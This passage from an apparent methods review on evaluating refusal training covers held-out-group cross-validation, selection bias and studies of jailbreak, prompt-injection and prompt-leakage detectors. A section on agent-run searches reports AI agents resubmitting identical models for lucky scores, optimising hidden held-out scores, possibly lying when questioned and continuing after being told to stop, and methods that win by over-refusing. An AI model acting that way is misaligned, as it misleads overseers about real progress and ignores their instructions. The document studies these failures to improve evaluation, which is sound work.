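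The theorem still allows estimators that work under extra assumptions. *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (2020) derives intervals that become exact as the dataset grows, if the training procedure is stable enough. Bates and colleagues instead use nested cross-validation, which repeats cross-validation inside many subsamples to measure how far off its estimates are. Both approaches were designed for many independent observations, and six harm domains are far too few for either to be reliable.

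O'Connell and Speiser also compare ways of choosing test sets. Random splits add noise because some observations appear in the test set more often than others, while ordinary K-fold cross-validation uses each one equally. Their proofs assume independent observations from one population, and harm domains don't meet that assumption. But it is probably still better to hold out every group once than to draw held-out groups at random, because random draws would give some groups more weight than others by chance.

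### The lowest score is biased downwards

Suppose a model's true refusal rate on harmful requests is 0.90 in each of ten groups, and the evaluator tests it on 100 requests per group. The observed rates will scatter around 0.90 with a standard error of 0.03. The lowest of the ten will average about 0.85, which makes one group look weaker than the others even though all ten have the same true rate.

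The bias shrinks as the number of requests per group grows. The expected minimum is about 0.80 with 25 requests per group and about 0.885 with 1,000. Adding groups lowers the expected minimum, because any one of them may score low by chance. Worst-group scores from two benchmarks are therefore comparable only if the benchmarks have similar numbers of groups and requests per group. The mean of the two lowest rates is also biased downward, but less so, with an expected value of about 0.86 in this example.

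A required minimum in every group has the same problem. If the rule demands an observed refusal rate of at least 0.85 in all ten groups, the model with a true rate of 0.90 everywhere fails about a third of the time. An evaluator can reduce these false alarms by testing the lowest group again on fresh requests and using only the second result for that group. The second result should be close to 0.90 if the first was bad luck, and will probably be low again if the model really is weak there. This requires keeping some requests unused in every group, because nobody knows beforehand which group will score lowest.

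### Comparing two methods

Requests that are difficult for one method are usually difficult for another, and a paired comparison uses this to reduce sampling error. For each request, the evaluator subtracts one method's result from the other's. The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √n, where n is the number of requests.

Suppose one method refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and another refuses 84. If the evaluator treats the two results as unrelated, the six-point difference has a standard error of 4.7 points. But if the methods disagree on only ten requests, with the first refusing eight of those and the second refusing the other two, the paired standard error is 3.1 points. The difference is still too small to be confident that the first method is better, but getting the same precision without pairing would take more than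 twice as many requests. Miller recommends reporting the paired differences and their standard errors whenever an evaluation covers several models. For three or more models, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which gives the same answer as the paired test when there are only two.

Groups can be paired too. The simplest paired test, the sign test, counts only how many groups each method wins. If two methods were equally good and each group were an independent coin toss, one of them would win all six groups with probability 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031, which is below the customary threshold of 0.05. The probability that one of them would win at least five of the six is 0.22. With only five groups, the test can't reach the threshold, because winning all five gives 0.0625.

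With six groups, a result also can't remain significant at the 0.05 level after correction for a second comparison. *evalci* corrects for every pairwise comparison, including those the user might not have reported. One of the corrections it offers, Holm's procedure, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, and 0.031 × 2 is above 0.05. With eight groups, a difference in the same direction in every group gives a p-value of 0.008, which can stay below 0.05 after correction for six comparisons. All of these p-values are somewhat too low because the test assumes independent groups and the folds share training data.

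In the earlier example, method A beats method B in five of six domains, and its mean is 0.032 higher. The six differences have a standard deviation of 0.27, so the 95% interval for the mean difference across groups like these runs from −0.25 to 0.31. The rotation therefore doesn't establish which method has the higher mean across such groups. It does show that A is worse on malware, where the gap of 0.51, measured on 50 harmful and 50 safe requests, is more than four standard errors.

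### Which intervals to report

An interval is only useful if the reader knows which kinds of variation it includes. Four are worth reporting:

| Result | How to calculate the interval | What the interval allows for |
|---|---|---|
| Score in each group | Resample requests, keeping paraphrases and all seeds' responses together | Other requests of the same kind |
| Mean over the listed groups | Combine the groups' standard errors, including the variation between seeds | Other requests and other training runs, for these groups |
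| Mean for groups like these | Use the spread of the K group scores and a t-distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom | Other groups too, if the listed ones are a fair sample |
| Difference between two methods | Calculate the difference in each group first, then proceed as above | The same variation as the chosen method of calculation |

In the first row of the variance table, the mean would have a 95% interval of about ±0.04 for the listed groups and ±0.12 for the wider population of similar groups. Publishing only the narrower interval could lead readers to apply it to new harm domains. Neither interval can establish whether the six chosen domains are representative of unlisted ones.

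The report should also give the score for every seed, since three seeds are too few to estimate well how much scores vary between seeds. The usual standard error is misleading for refusal rates near 0 or 1. If a model refuses all 100 harmful requests, the interval based on the standard error has zero width, while the Wilson interval, a common alternative, runs from 0.963 to 1.

### When held-out groups become tuning data

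All of these intervals assume that the evaluator chose the method before seeing its scores. Suppose instead that a team tests ten methods, each with a true mean of 0.80 and an independent measurement error of 0.02. The highest observed mean will be about 0.83 on average, or about 0.85 with 150 methods. The top-scoring method is no better than the rest and would probably score near 0.80 on a new set of requests.

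Fresh requests remove this kind of luck, but the winning method may really suit the six groups without suiting others. For example, a team might respond to a bad malware score by adding more technical examples to the other five groups, then keep the change because the malware score rises. Even though no malware requests entered the training data, the team has done the test-domain validation that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reject.

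If a program chooses the method, the evaluator can repeat the choice inside every fold. The program would pick the best of the 150 methods using only the five training groups, and the evaluator would test that method on the sixth. This is the same procedure as the inner hold-out for learning rates, applied to whole methods. Repeating the choice doesn't work when people make it after reading results, because they can't forget the malware failures when they move on to the next fold.

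The remedy for those choices is to test on a final group that played no part in them. With seven harm domains, a team can run as many rotations as it likes over six, settle on a method, train on all six and test once on the seventh. The team should pick the seventh before the first rotation, and preferably someone else should store it. If the team revises the method after a disappointing final score, the seventh group has become tuning data, and the team needs another new group to test the revised method.

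Testing on a single final group can reveal that a method only works on the groups used in development, but it cannot measure how much results vary across new groups. A team with only six groups would also have less training data throughout development if it set one aside. Doing so is probably still worthwhile if the team expects to compare dozens of methods, but less so if it is choosing between two recipes it wrote down in advance.

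### A search with 150 methods per problem

Repeated selection has become a more pressing problem because AI agents can now try training methods much faster than people can. In the August 2026 Anthropic study mentioned earlier, Chen and colleagues had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier work, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received a score and tried again. They could see one another's results on a leaderboard.

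For each problem, the score combined three to five benchmarks, and one more was hidden from the agents. The table gives the number of methods and the winning score from Chen and colleagues, and how the hidden benchmark differed from the scored ones.

| Problem | Methods scored | Headroom closed by the winner | What was new in the hidden benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 44 | 96% | Choices in text adventure games |
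| Deception | 163 | 82% | Other incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection | 151 | 79% | A model that uses tools |
| Jailbreaks | 152 | 67% | Another family of attacks and another grader |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% | Scenes with two people, other occupations |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% | A different regulation |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% | Other games from the same collection |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40% | Checking summaries against a text |
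| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 221 | 26% | Repeated pressure over several turns |

On all ten problems, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The sign test gives a p-value of 0.002, so this was very unlikely to be luck. However, doing better than an untrained model is a low standard.

Each problem had one fixed hidden benchmark, so the study shows that gains carried over to that benchmark, but it isn't a leave-one-group-out evaluation. A different hidden benchmark might have given a different result. For jailbreaks, the problem closest to refusal training, the hidden benchmark changed the attack and the grader but did not hold out a harm domain.

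The researchers did use the hidden benchmark for one choice. They took the leading methods on each leaderboard and picked the one with the highest hidden score for further tests. They state that this made the benchmark a validation set for those tests. The untouched test was an audit with Petri. In Petri, one language model invents scenarios to provoke the misbehaviour and another grades the conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The selected methods did better than the untrained models on almost every problem, in conversations of one, three and five turns. They also kept their gains on the hidden benchmark when the researchers applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

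A capability check disqualified any method that clearly damaged general ability. A method failed if the trained model's 95% interval on a test of knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following lay entirely below the untrained model's interval. Each test had only 200 to 300 questions, so the intervals were wide and sampling error made the check easier to pass. Instruction-following scores fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, but every winner still passed. Chen and colleagues calculate that the check can detect only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points.

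The safety scores were noisy as well. The benchmarks averaged around 200 examples each, but the researchers accepted any with at least 25. A score of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.03 with 200 examples and 0.09 with 25. If the untrained model scored 0.50, those errors equal 6 and 18 percentage points of headroom closed.

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 training ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the ten problems, and trained each with three seeds. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues note that the agents' figure is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 methods whose scores are noisy. The people also could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison, which seems right.

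They also audited methods from different positions on two of the leaderboards. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 in the audit, a method near the bottom of the ranking scored 8.1, one near the middle scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. On prompt injection, the scores in the same order were 8.7, 7.8, 2.5 and 2.1. Nearly all the improvement came between the bottom and the middle. The top methods may owe their rank partly to luck or to suiting the scored benchmarks, but real improvements that gradually become smaller would produce the same pattern. The researchers acknowledge that four methods on each of two problems are too few to distinguish these explanations.

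### Optimising a single benchmark

Chen and colleagues then tested whether it mattered that the agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, by running a team on prompt injection with only one scored benchmark. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on the two prompt-injection benchmarks not used in selection.

A larger experiment studied jailbreaks, which are more closely related to refusal. Three teams of eight agents trained and scored 453 methods in total, with each team optimising for one benchmark of harmful requests.

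| Benchmark that the team optimised | Headroom closed on it by the median agent's best method |
|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% |

The researchers tested each team's winner on three scores that the team had not optimised, one of which measured whether the model still answered harmless prompts. For each team, one score rose, two fell, and the average change was within 0.03 of zero. A team that looked only at its own benchmark would have reported a large safety gain, and a team with one held-out benchmark might have chosen the one that rose. This is a good reason to test on several held-out groups instead of one, although the study did not rotate which groups were held out.

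Many of the highest scores came from refusing more prompts of all kinds. On HarmBench, methods that failed the over-refusal check closed 80.1% of the headroom, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless prompts. Without the check, the best-scoring of several hundred methods would almost certainly have been one that makes the model over-refuse.

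Even a good check passes some borderline cases when there are hundreds of attempts. In a separate week-long search on a model with 72 billion parameters, agents submitted 227 versions. The best version that passed had an over-refusal interval of 1.004 to 1.030, where lower is better. The limit was 1.005, so the lower end of the interval passed by 0.001. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this verdict contains real measurement noise. The agents were optimising Petri scores in this search, so Petri could not also serve as the held-out test.

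### Agents that submit the same thing again

Agents can also exploit measurement noise on purpose. Chen and colleagues checked the records of 1,601 methods for cheating and confirmed it in 39. (The counts per problem in their chart add up to 1,660 rather than 1,601, and the paper does not explain the difference.) In 26 of the 39, the agent submitted the same model again in the hope of a higher score. One of these repeats reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none became a method that the researchers reported.

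Arcadia Impact, which also runs automated alignment research, saw similar behaviour when it showed agents their held-out scores. Four to six Claude agents work for about 16 hours and submit a couple of hundred results, which are scored on held-out data and ranked on a leaderboard. In a run on teaching a model artificial concepts, one agent dismissed the public score as uninformative and began optimising the held-out score directly. Another concluded that the held-out score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical configurations in a row.

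The researcher in charge had thought the run went well, and the best score had risen steadily. The team found the problem only by pausing agents partway through and asking what they were working on. Agents could lie when asked, so this check may miss cases. In another run, where a language model graded a piece of writing, all the agents ended up resubmitting almost unchanged text again and again to get a lucky grade. They largely continued after the researchers told them to stop.

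These are a few case studies, and none involved refusal training, but the difference between the two set-ups matters for a rotation. Chen and colleagues kept the hidden benchmark in a separate user account that the agents could not read, and never showed them its scores. Arcadia's agents could not read the held-out data either, but they received a score after every submission, which was enough to tune against the data. A team that lets agents search for refusal recipes should therefore withhold the final group's scores as well as its requests. It should also log every submission, including repeats, so readers know how many attempts the winning score was chosen from.

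## Results when data sources and harm domains are held out

No one appears to have published a study that trains a language model to refuse harmful requests while leaving out each harm domain in turn. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that trained models on one domain and tested them on another. Researchers have left out each group in turn when training classifiers to detect harmful prompts, but the groups were data sources or types of attack rather than harm domains.

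### Training on a single harm domain

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023, to follow general instructions without any safety training. More than 90% of the resulting model's responses to harmful requests were unsafe. The researchers then trained copies of this model on 1,000 examples each, half of them ordinary helpful answers and half safe responses to harmful requests. The harmful requests covered many domains for the "broad" models, but only harassment or only illegal acts for the "narrow" models.

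To create a held-out domain, the researchers removed requests that also involved weapons from the harassment data, and requests that also involved misinformation from the data on illegal acts. A larger language model wrote the safe responses by criticising and revising unsafe ones according to a "constitution", a written set of principles. Three of the four constitutions drew on ethical theories (consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics), and the fourth described an assistant that defers to humans. The researchers trained one narrow model on each combination of the two training domains and four constitutions, eight in total.

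All eight narrow models were much safer than the starting model, both on HarmBench as a whole and on the domain missing from their training data. Even the weakest gave harmful responses about 56 percentage points less often. The narrow models were less safe than the broad ones. Both kinds trained on the same number of examples, so this difference is probably due to the missing domains.

The choice of constitution also mattered more when the domain was new. On misinformation, the broad models did equally well with all three ethical theories, but among the narrow models, the consequentialist one did worse than the other two. Testing only on familiar domains would have missed this difference.

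This is encouraging evidence that safety training carries over between harm domains, but it covers only two held-out domains and one small model. The overall HarmBench scores also include the domain each narrow model was trained on. More importantly, HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so the scores do not rule out over-refusal, and the researchers counted harmful responses rather than refusals.

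Del Pinal and colleagues favour an explanation in which pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters and later training brings out one of them. They asked the models whether they would endorse 360 statements typical of different ethical outlooks. Most models, including the narrowly trained ones, leaned towards the outlook of their own constitution, although the deferential models did so less clearly. If this explanation is right, narrow training can improve behaviour in a held-out domain by drawing on what the model learned about that domain in pretraining. Orgad and colleagues filtered out requests that belonged to both of the categories they compared. They suggest another explanation for transfer, that models use a shared mechanism to generate different types of harmful response.

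OpenAI has used similar designs when training models for beneficial traits. In one experiment it trained only on health data, and in another it excluded health and science data. It measured broader behaviour than refusal, so a model could improve on its measures without getting better at telling harmful requests from safe ones.

### Leaving out each data source

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) holds out each data source in turn, although it tests classifiers and involves no refusal training. Fomin collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, and 47% of the prompts were malicious. The malicious prompts included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and attempts to override an application's instructions. The benign prompts ranged from general questions to office emails.

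Fomin ran each prompt through a language model and recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the end of the user's message. Fomin then trained a simple classifier, logistic regression, on these activations to separate malicious from benign prompts, without changing the language model. Fomin merged one dataset of 114 prompts into a very similar one, which left 17 folds.

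The main measure is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen malicious prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

| Language model supplying the activations | AUC, ordinary cross-validation | AUC, each dataset held out | Published gap in points |
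|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The two AUCs in the last row differ by 16.9 points, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. Llama's AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912, so the share of malicious-benign pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The four models score almost identically under ordinary cross-validation, but the rotation clearly separates Llama and Gemma from the two Qwen models.

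Testing on the datasets' official test sets did not reveal the problem either. The AUC for Llama was 0.997, because those prompts came from the same sources as the training data. On one dataset of jailbreaks and benign prompts, accuracy was 94.5% on the official test set and 69.1% when the whole dataset was left out of training. The two figures come from different samples, so the 25.4-point gap is approximate.

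Fomin chose which layer of the language model to read by comparing accuracy on the held-out datasets. This is a mild form of test-domain validation, and it probably makes the held-out scores slightly too high, which would affect the size of the gap. The effect should be negligible for Llama, because Fomin used the final layer by default even though another layer did marginally better.

The other choice, pooling scores from 17 classifiers to compute the AUC in each row, may exaggerate the gap because the classifiers may not use the same scale. The best threshold for calling a prompt malicious ranged from 0.01 for some held-out datasets to 0.73 for another. A benign prompt from one fold can therefore score higher than a malicious prompt from another, even if each classifier ranks its own prompts well.

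### Datasets with only one kind of prompt

Fomin had to do some pooling because AUC cannot be computed separately for 11 of the 17 datasets. Six of these contain only malicious prompts, and five contain only benign ones. The table shows accuracy for some of the held-out datasets with Llama-3.1-8B.

| Held-out dataset | Share of malicious prompts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 100% | 42.8% |
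| BIPIA | 95% | 63.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 77.8% |
| Enron emails | 0% | 82.6% |
| AdvBench | 100% | 90.8% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 96.7% |
| InjecAgent | 100% | 98.9% |
| Dolly | 0% | 99.6% |

The figure for HarmBench is the share of malicious prompts that the classifier caught, and the figure for Dolly is the share of benign prompts that it let through. A classifier that called everything benign would score 0% on HarmBench and 100% on Dolly. The spread from 42.8% to 99.6% therefore mixes two abilities. In a refusal test, neither dataset alone would give a refusal score, because each supplies only one of the two rates.

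Single-class datasets also make ordinary cross-validation too easy. If every email from Enron is benign, a classifier can label the test emails correctly by recognising their format. To measure how recognisable the sources are, Fomin trained another classifier to identify each prompt's dataset. It was right 96.6% of the time with features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many more features that are easier to interpret. With the raw activations used in the main test, it was right 89.1% of the time. Guessing would be right 5.6% of the time.

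But single-class datasets do not account for the whole gap. Excluding BIPIA, which is almost entirely malicious, leaves five mixed datasets. Accuracy on these was still 12.5 points lower in the rotation than in ordinary cross-validation, with losses ranging from 3.4 to 22.2 points. These accuracy losses are not directly comparable with the 8.4-point fall in AUC.

The comparison between AdvBench and HarmBench is fairer, since both contain only harmful requests. The classifier caught 90.8% of the requests in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench. The gap may be partly because a quarter of HarmBench's text requests ask for copyrighted material, which may look harmless to a classifier trained on other sources. Reading the activations a few tokens later raised detection on HarmBench to 65.0% but lowered it from 71.4% to 29.1% on a dataset of email attacks. With a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B,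 detection on HarmBench was still only 45.5% or 51.7%, depending on the layer.

A good result on one language model may not carry over to another. InjecAgent is a set of attacks on models that use tools. The classifier caught 98.9% of these attacks using activations from Llama-3.1-8B, but none using activations from Qwen-3.5-2B.

### Leaving out whole categories of attack

When Fomin held out either HarmBench or AdvBench, the other stayed in the training data. To see how much this helped, Fomin also held out whole categories, each containing several datasets.

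| Category | Accuracy, one dataset held out | Accuracy, whole category held out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Instructions hidden in outside material | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Accuracy on plain harmful requests fell by 26.5 points, while the other categories changed little. Fomin found that AdvBench and HarmBench produce similar activations, so when one was held out, the other was a close substitute. Related targets seemed to substitute for each other in the same way in Tekiroğlu and colleagues' study of hate speech. For plain harmful requests, holding out one dataset at a time greatly overstated how well the classifier would handle new material.

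Removing related data did not always lower detection, which rose by 9.9 points on the email attacks when the two other datasets in that category were also left out of training. Fomin prefers holding out single datasets, partly because results vary more within categories than between them. However, the drop for plain harmful requests is a strong reason to test holding out both single datasets and whole categories when two sources are closely related.

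Fraud, weapons and malware requests all fall under "plain harmful requests", so these categories do not separate harm domains, and the experiment does not show whether a classifier trained on fraud and weapons requests would recognise malware requests.

### Seven remedies

Fomin tried seven ways to make the classifier rely less on the source of a prompt. The first six used Llama-3.1-8B, and the last used Gemma-3-27B.

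| Remedy | Change in the held-out result, in points |
|---|---|
| Penalise activations that reveal the source | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the source | −1.75 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Give attack categories equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 or −0.1, depending on the method |
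| Ignore 22 features that depend on particular datasets | +0.7 |

None of them came close to closing the gap. The penalty also gave unstable results, with a gain of 13 points on one dataset and a loss of 9 on another. Fomin did not try every setting and does not rule out a better one.

The second remedy, removing those 16 directions from the activations, raised detection of the email attacks by 21.4 points but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. When Fomin removed 16 random directions instead, the overall result changed by only 0.02 points on average. The information that identifies a source therefore seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack, so removing one damages the other. Fomin treats this as consistent with overlap, not as proof that one signal depends on the other.

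Of the 50 features with the largest weights in the Llama classifier, 14 lost more than half their weight or changed direction when some dataset was left out of training. When Fomin removed all 14, the average AUC on mixed datasets only fell from 0.867 to 0.866, probably because other features carried much the same information. Finding features that depend on the source is therefore not enough to establish that they cause the gap.

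### Detection and refusal

Fomin states that the analysis shows what the classifier detects, not whether the language model would comply or refuse. The model may answer requests that the classifier catches and refuse others that the classifier misses, because the model's refusal training used different data.

The prompts also differ from those in a refusal test. Only AdvBench and HarmBench consist of plain harmful requests, and together they supply 920 of the 105,000 prompts. Most of the malicious prompts are attacks on a model's instructions. Depending on the application, the model should either refuse such a prompt or ignore the attack and finish the user's task. The 8.4-point gap therefore poorly predicts how much a refusal score would fall when a data source is held out.

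Fomin also compared the classifier with Llama Guard, a finished safety classifier. Llama Guard caught 97.4% of the plain harmful requests and wrongly flagged 3.0% of benign prompts. At the same false-alarm rate, Fomin's classifier caught 63.9%. This suggests that the requests are not inherently hard to detect. It does not show that Llama Guard generalises better, since nobody held those datasets, or similar material, out of its training.

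Fomin's check for recognisable sources would transfer easily to refusal research. Before training, an evaluator can fit a simple classifier to predict the source of each request. If the classifier is almost always right and some sources contain only harmful or only safe requests, a model could learn to refuse based on the source. Collecting both harmful and safe requests from each source would remove the most obvious version of this shortcut.

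### When a held-out score is close to perfect

Two studies of attack detectors held out families of attack (sets of attacks produced by the same method) and got very different results. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) built a detector that uses patterns in how similar a user's successive queries are to identify attempts to make a chatbot reveal its system prompt. They held out each of four families in turn from both training and validation. On average, the detector caught 99.98% of the test cases from the held-out family, with no false alarms.

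The detector did better in this rotation than in the main evaluation, where it caught between 91.14% and 100% of attacks and flagged up to 3.4% of benign queries. Unfamiliar attacks should normally be harder to catch, so the cases in the rotation were probably easier. About half of them were benign, while the main evaluation had nine benign queries for every attack. Only the attacks in the rotation came from a new group, since the benign prompts were a random tenth of the same collection that supplied the training prompts.

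The detector did somewhat worse on other data. Subtracting the false alarm rate from the detection rate gives a figure comparable to a refusal score:

| Test | Attacks caught | False alarms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out families, average | 99.98% | 0.00% | 1.00 |
| All four families mixed with WildChat conversations | 98.00% | 3.40% | 0.95 |
| Jailbreaks, a different type of attack | 93.65% | 10.11% | 0.84 |

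In the second row, the attack types were familiar and the benign conversations were more varied, yet the result was worse than in the rotation. The rotation's near-perfect score shows that the four families share some property that distinguishes them from one collection of benign prompts. It does not show that a new family will have that property, or that other harmless conversations will lack it.

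In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) tested a detector that needs no training. It tracks how uncertain a language model is about each next token (a word or part of a word) and raises an alarm when the accumulated uncertainty passes a threshold. They tuned only this threshold in each fold, averaged results over six language models, and repeated the rotation with three, four and five families of attack.

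The table compares the detector with an older method that looks for short stretches of improbable text. The scores are F1, the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of attacks caught.

| Families in the rotation | Older method | New detector, standard setting | New detector, high-sensitivity setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
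| 5 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

On unfamiliar attacks, the new detector has a higher F1 than the older method at the high-sensitivity setting and a lower F1 at the standard setting, always by 0.03 or less. Neither method has a convincing lead, since the new detector's F1 at the high-sensitivity setting had a standard deviation of about 0.15 across folds and language models. The comparison also favored the older method, because the researchers used whichever version of it did best in each fold. Alshaalan and Rodrigues report both settings and treat the standard one as their main result elsewhere in the paper. The high-sensitivity results alone would have shown a small but consistent advantage for the new detector.

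The low F1 values may reflect the smaller share of attacks in each fold rather than a failure on new families. In ordinary cross-validation, where half the prompts were attacks, the detector's F1 at the standard setting was between 0.77 and 0.85. Each fold of the rotation contains only one family of 100 to 312 attacks. Suppose a detector catches 85% of attacks and wrongly flags 22% of benign prompts. Its F1 is 0.82 with equal numbers of each but 0.57 with 200 attacks and 1,012 benign prompts, even though the difference between the two rates is 0.63 in both cases.

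AUC also does not depend on the mixture. At the high-sensitivity setting, it was about 0.87 to 0.90 in the rotations, much as in ordinary cross-validation. This similarity is not evidence that learning carried over to the held-out families, because the detector learned only a threshold from the attacks, and AUC does not use a threshold. Leaving a family out of the tuning data therefore could not change the AUC for that family.

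In a refusal study, scores near 1 in every fold would deserve the same scrutiny, because the harmful requests might, for instance, share a style that the safe ones lack. An evaluator can check for this by training a simple classifier on word counts alone, using the same folds. If the classifier also separates harmful from safe requests almost perfectly, the test is too easy to show that the model learned what makes a request harmful. The evaluator could then write safe requests that closely match the harmful ones and test the saved models again without further training.

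## Results when languages are held out

Holding out languages has been tested on a larger scale than holding out harm domains. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, trained chat models to refuse harmful requests in 44 languages and tested them in 60, including 16 that were absent from the training. They used a single fixed split, holding out the same 16 languages for every model rather than rotating them.

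### Training in 44 languages and testing in 60

Harmful requests in many languages are hard to collect, partly because language models with strong safety training refuse to translate them. Neuwinger and colleagues avoided this problem by using templates. A language model took an English request, replaced the phrases that made it harmful with labelled gaps, and translated the rest. It then filled the gaps in the target language, once with harmful terms and once with harmless ones, to produce closely matched harmful and safe requests. A second language model checked the results.

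The training requests came from WildGuardMix, a public collection, and the test requests came from 200 HarmBench behaviours, so the data source was new in every test language, including the 44 used in training. The models were trained first on example responses and then, using direct preference optimisation, on pairs of better and worse responses.

The table gives percentages, excluding English, for three open chat models before and after both stages. Attack success is the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer. The over-refusal figures are averages of the published rates for each language.

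| Model | Languages | Attack success before | Attack success after | Over-refusal before | Over-refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 43 seen | 10.2 | 1.1 | 11.4 | 6.5 |
| Apertus-8B | 16 held out | 11.0 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 43 seen | 24.3 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 22.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 16 held out | 15.1 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 14.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43 seen | 16.0 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 held out | 16.0 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 6.8 |

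After training, attack success in the held-out languages was at most 1.2 percentage points higher than in the seen ones. Neuwinger and colleagues conclude that the models learned a refusal behaviour that carries over between languages. The gap looks small partly because all the final rates are close to zero. Apertus gave unsafe answers about twice as often in the held-out languages as in the seen ones. Training reduced its attack success by 89% in the seen languages and 79% in the held-out ones. The reductions for Olmo were 88% and 78%, and for Llama about 87% in both. The researchers also compared their judge with two others on 5,000 responses, but they could not reliably confirm differences below two points, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

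Olmo's result is much less impressive when over-refusal counts too. In the held-out languages, attack success fell by 11.8 points, but over-refusal rose by the same amount, leaving no net improvement. Apertus and Llama had net improvements of about 10 and 11 points.

Even for those two models, the refusal rate on safe requests rose by 7 to 15 points in Basque, Irish and Welsh, though it fell in Armenian and Georgian. The training included helpful answers to harmless requests, but only in the 44 languages. Learning which requests to answer may carry over to other languages less well than learning to refuse. The measured over-refusal rates are probably too high throughout. In a study covering 11 languages, safety experts agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the benign ones, so some of the refusals may have been correct.

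The averages also hide two clear failures. Apertus's attack success fell only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa, while none of the other 14 held-out languages ended above 2.1%. The worst-group score would have been 9.7%, compared with an average of 2.3%. On requests that mention local groups, places or events, Apertus's average for held-out languages fell from 13.7% to 0.1%, but this excludes Zulu, for which Neuwinger and colleagues had no such requests.

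Attack success can rise even in a language included in training. Attacks on Olmo in Amharic, one of the 44 training languages, succeeded 5.8% of the time before training and 23.1% after. Perhaps Olmo's Amharic was too incoherent before training for many of its answers to count as unsafe, and training improved its Amharic more than its refusals.

### Relatives in the training data

Most of the 16 held-out languages have a close relative among the training languages.

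| Held-out language | Closest relatives in training | Script present in training |
|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | Russian, Ukrainian | Yes |
| Bosnian | Croatian, Serbian | Yes |
| Catalan, Galician | Spanish, Portuguese | Yes |
| Icelandic | Danish, Norwegian, Swedish | Yes |
| Luxembourgish | German, Swiss German | Yes |
| Nepali, Urdu | Hindi | Yes |
| Maltese | Arabic | Yes |
| Zulu | Swahili | Yes |
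| Hausa | Arabic and Amharic, both distant | Yes |
| Irish, Welsh | Other Indo-European languages, but none from the Celtic branch | Yes |
| Armenian | Other Indo-European languages, but none from its own branch | No |
| Basque | None | Yes |
| Georgian | None | No |

Bosnian is hardly new to a model trained on Croatian and Serbian, since speakers of the three understand one another easily. Of the 16 held-out languages, only Basque and Georgian have no relative in the training data, and only Armenian and Georgian use a script absent from it. None of the 16 comes from East or South-East Asia.

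The first ten languages in the table, which have close relatives in the training data, did about as well as the other six. Average attack success after training was 2.2% for the ten and 2.4% for the six with Apertus, 3.3% and 3.4% with Olmo, and 2.2% and 2.0% with Llama. The ten should have done better if close relatives mattered most, as Tekiroğlu and colleagues concluded for replies to hate speech. However, with rates this low, a modest benefit from relatives would be hard to see.

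Apertus's results in five African languages suggest that poorly covered languages may need their own training data. After training, attack success was between 1.2% and 1.4% in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba, which were in the training data, but 6.9% in Hausa and 9.7% in Zulu, which were not. Five languages are a small sample, however, and over-refusal in Yoruba rose from 0% to 27.3%, so part of the improvement there came from refusing more requests of every kind.

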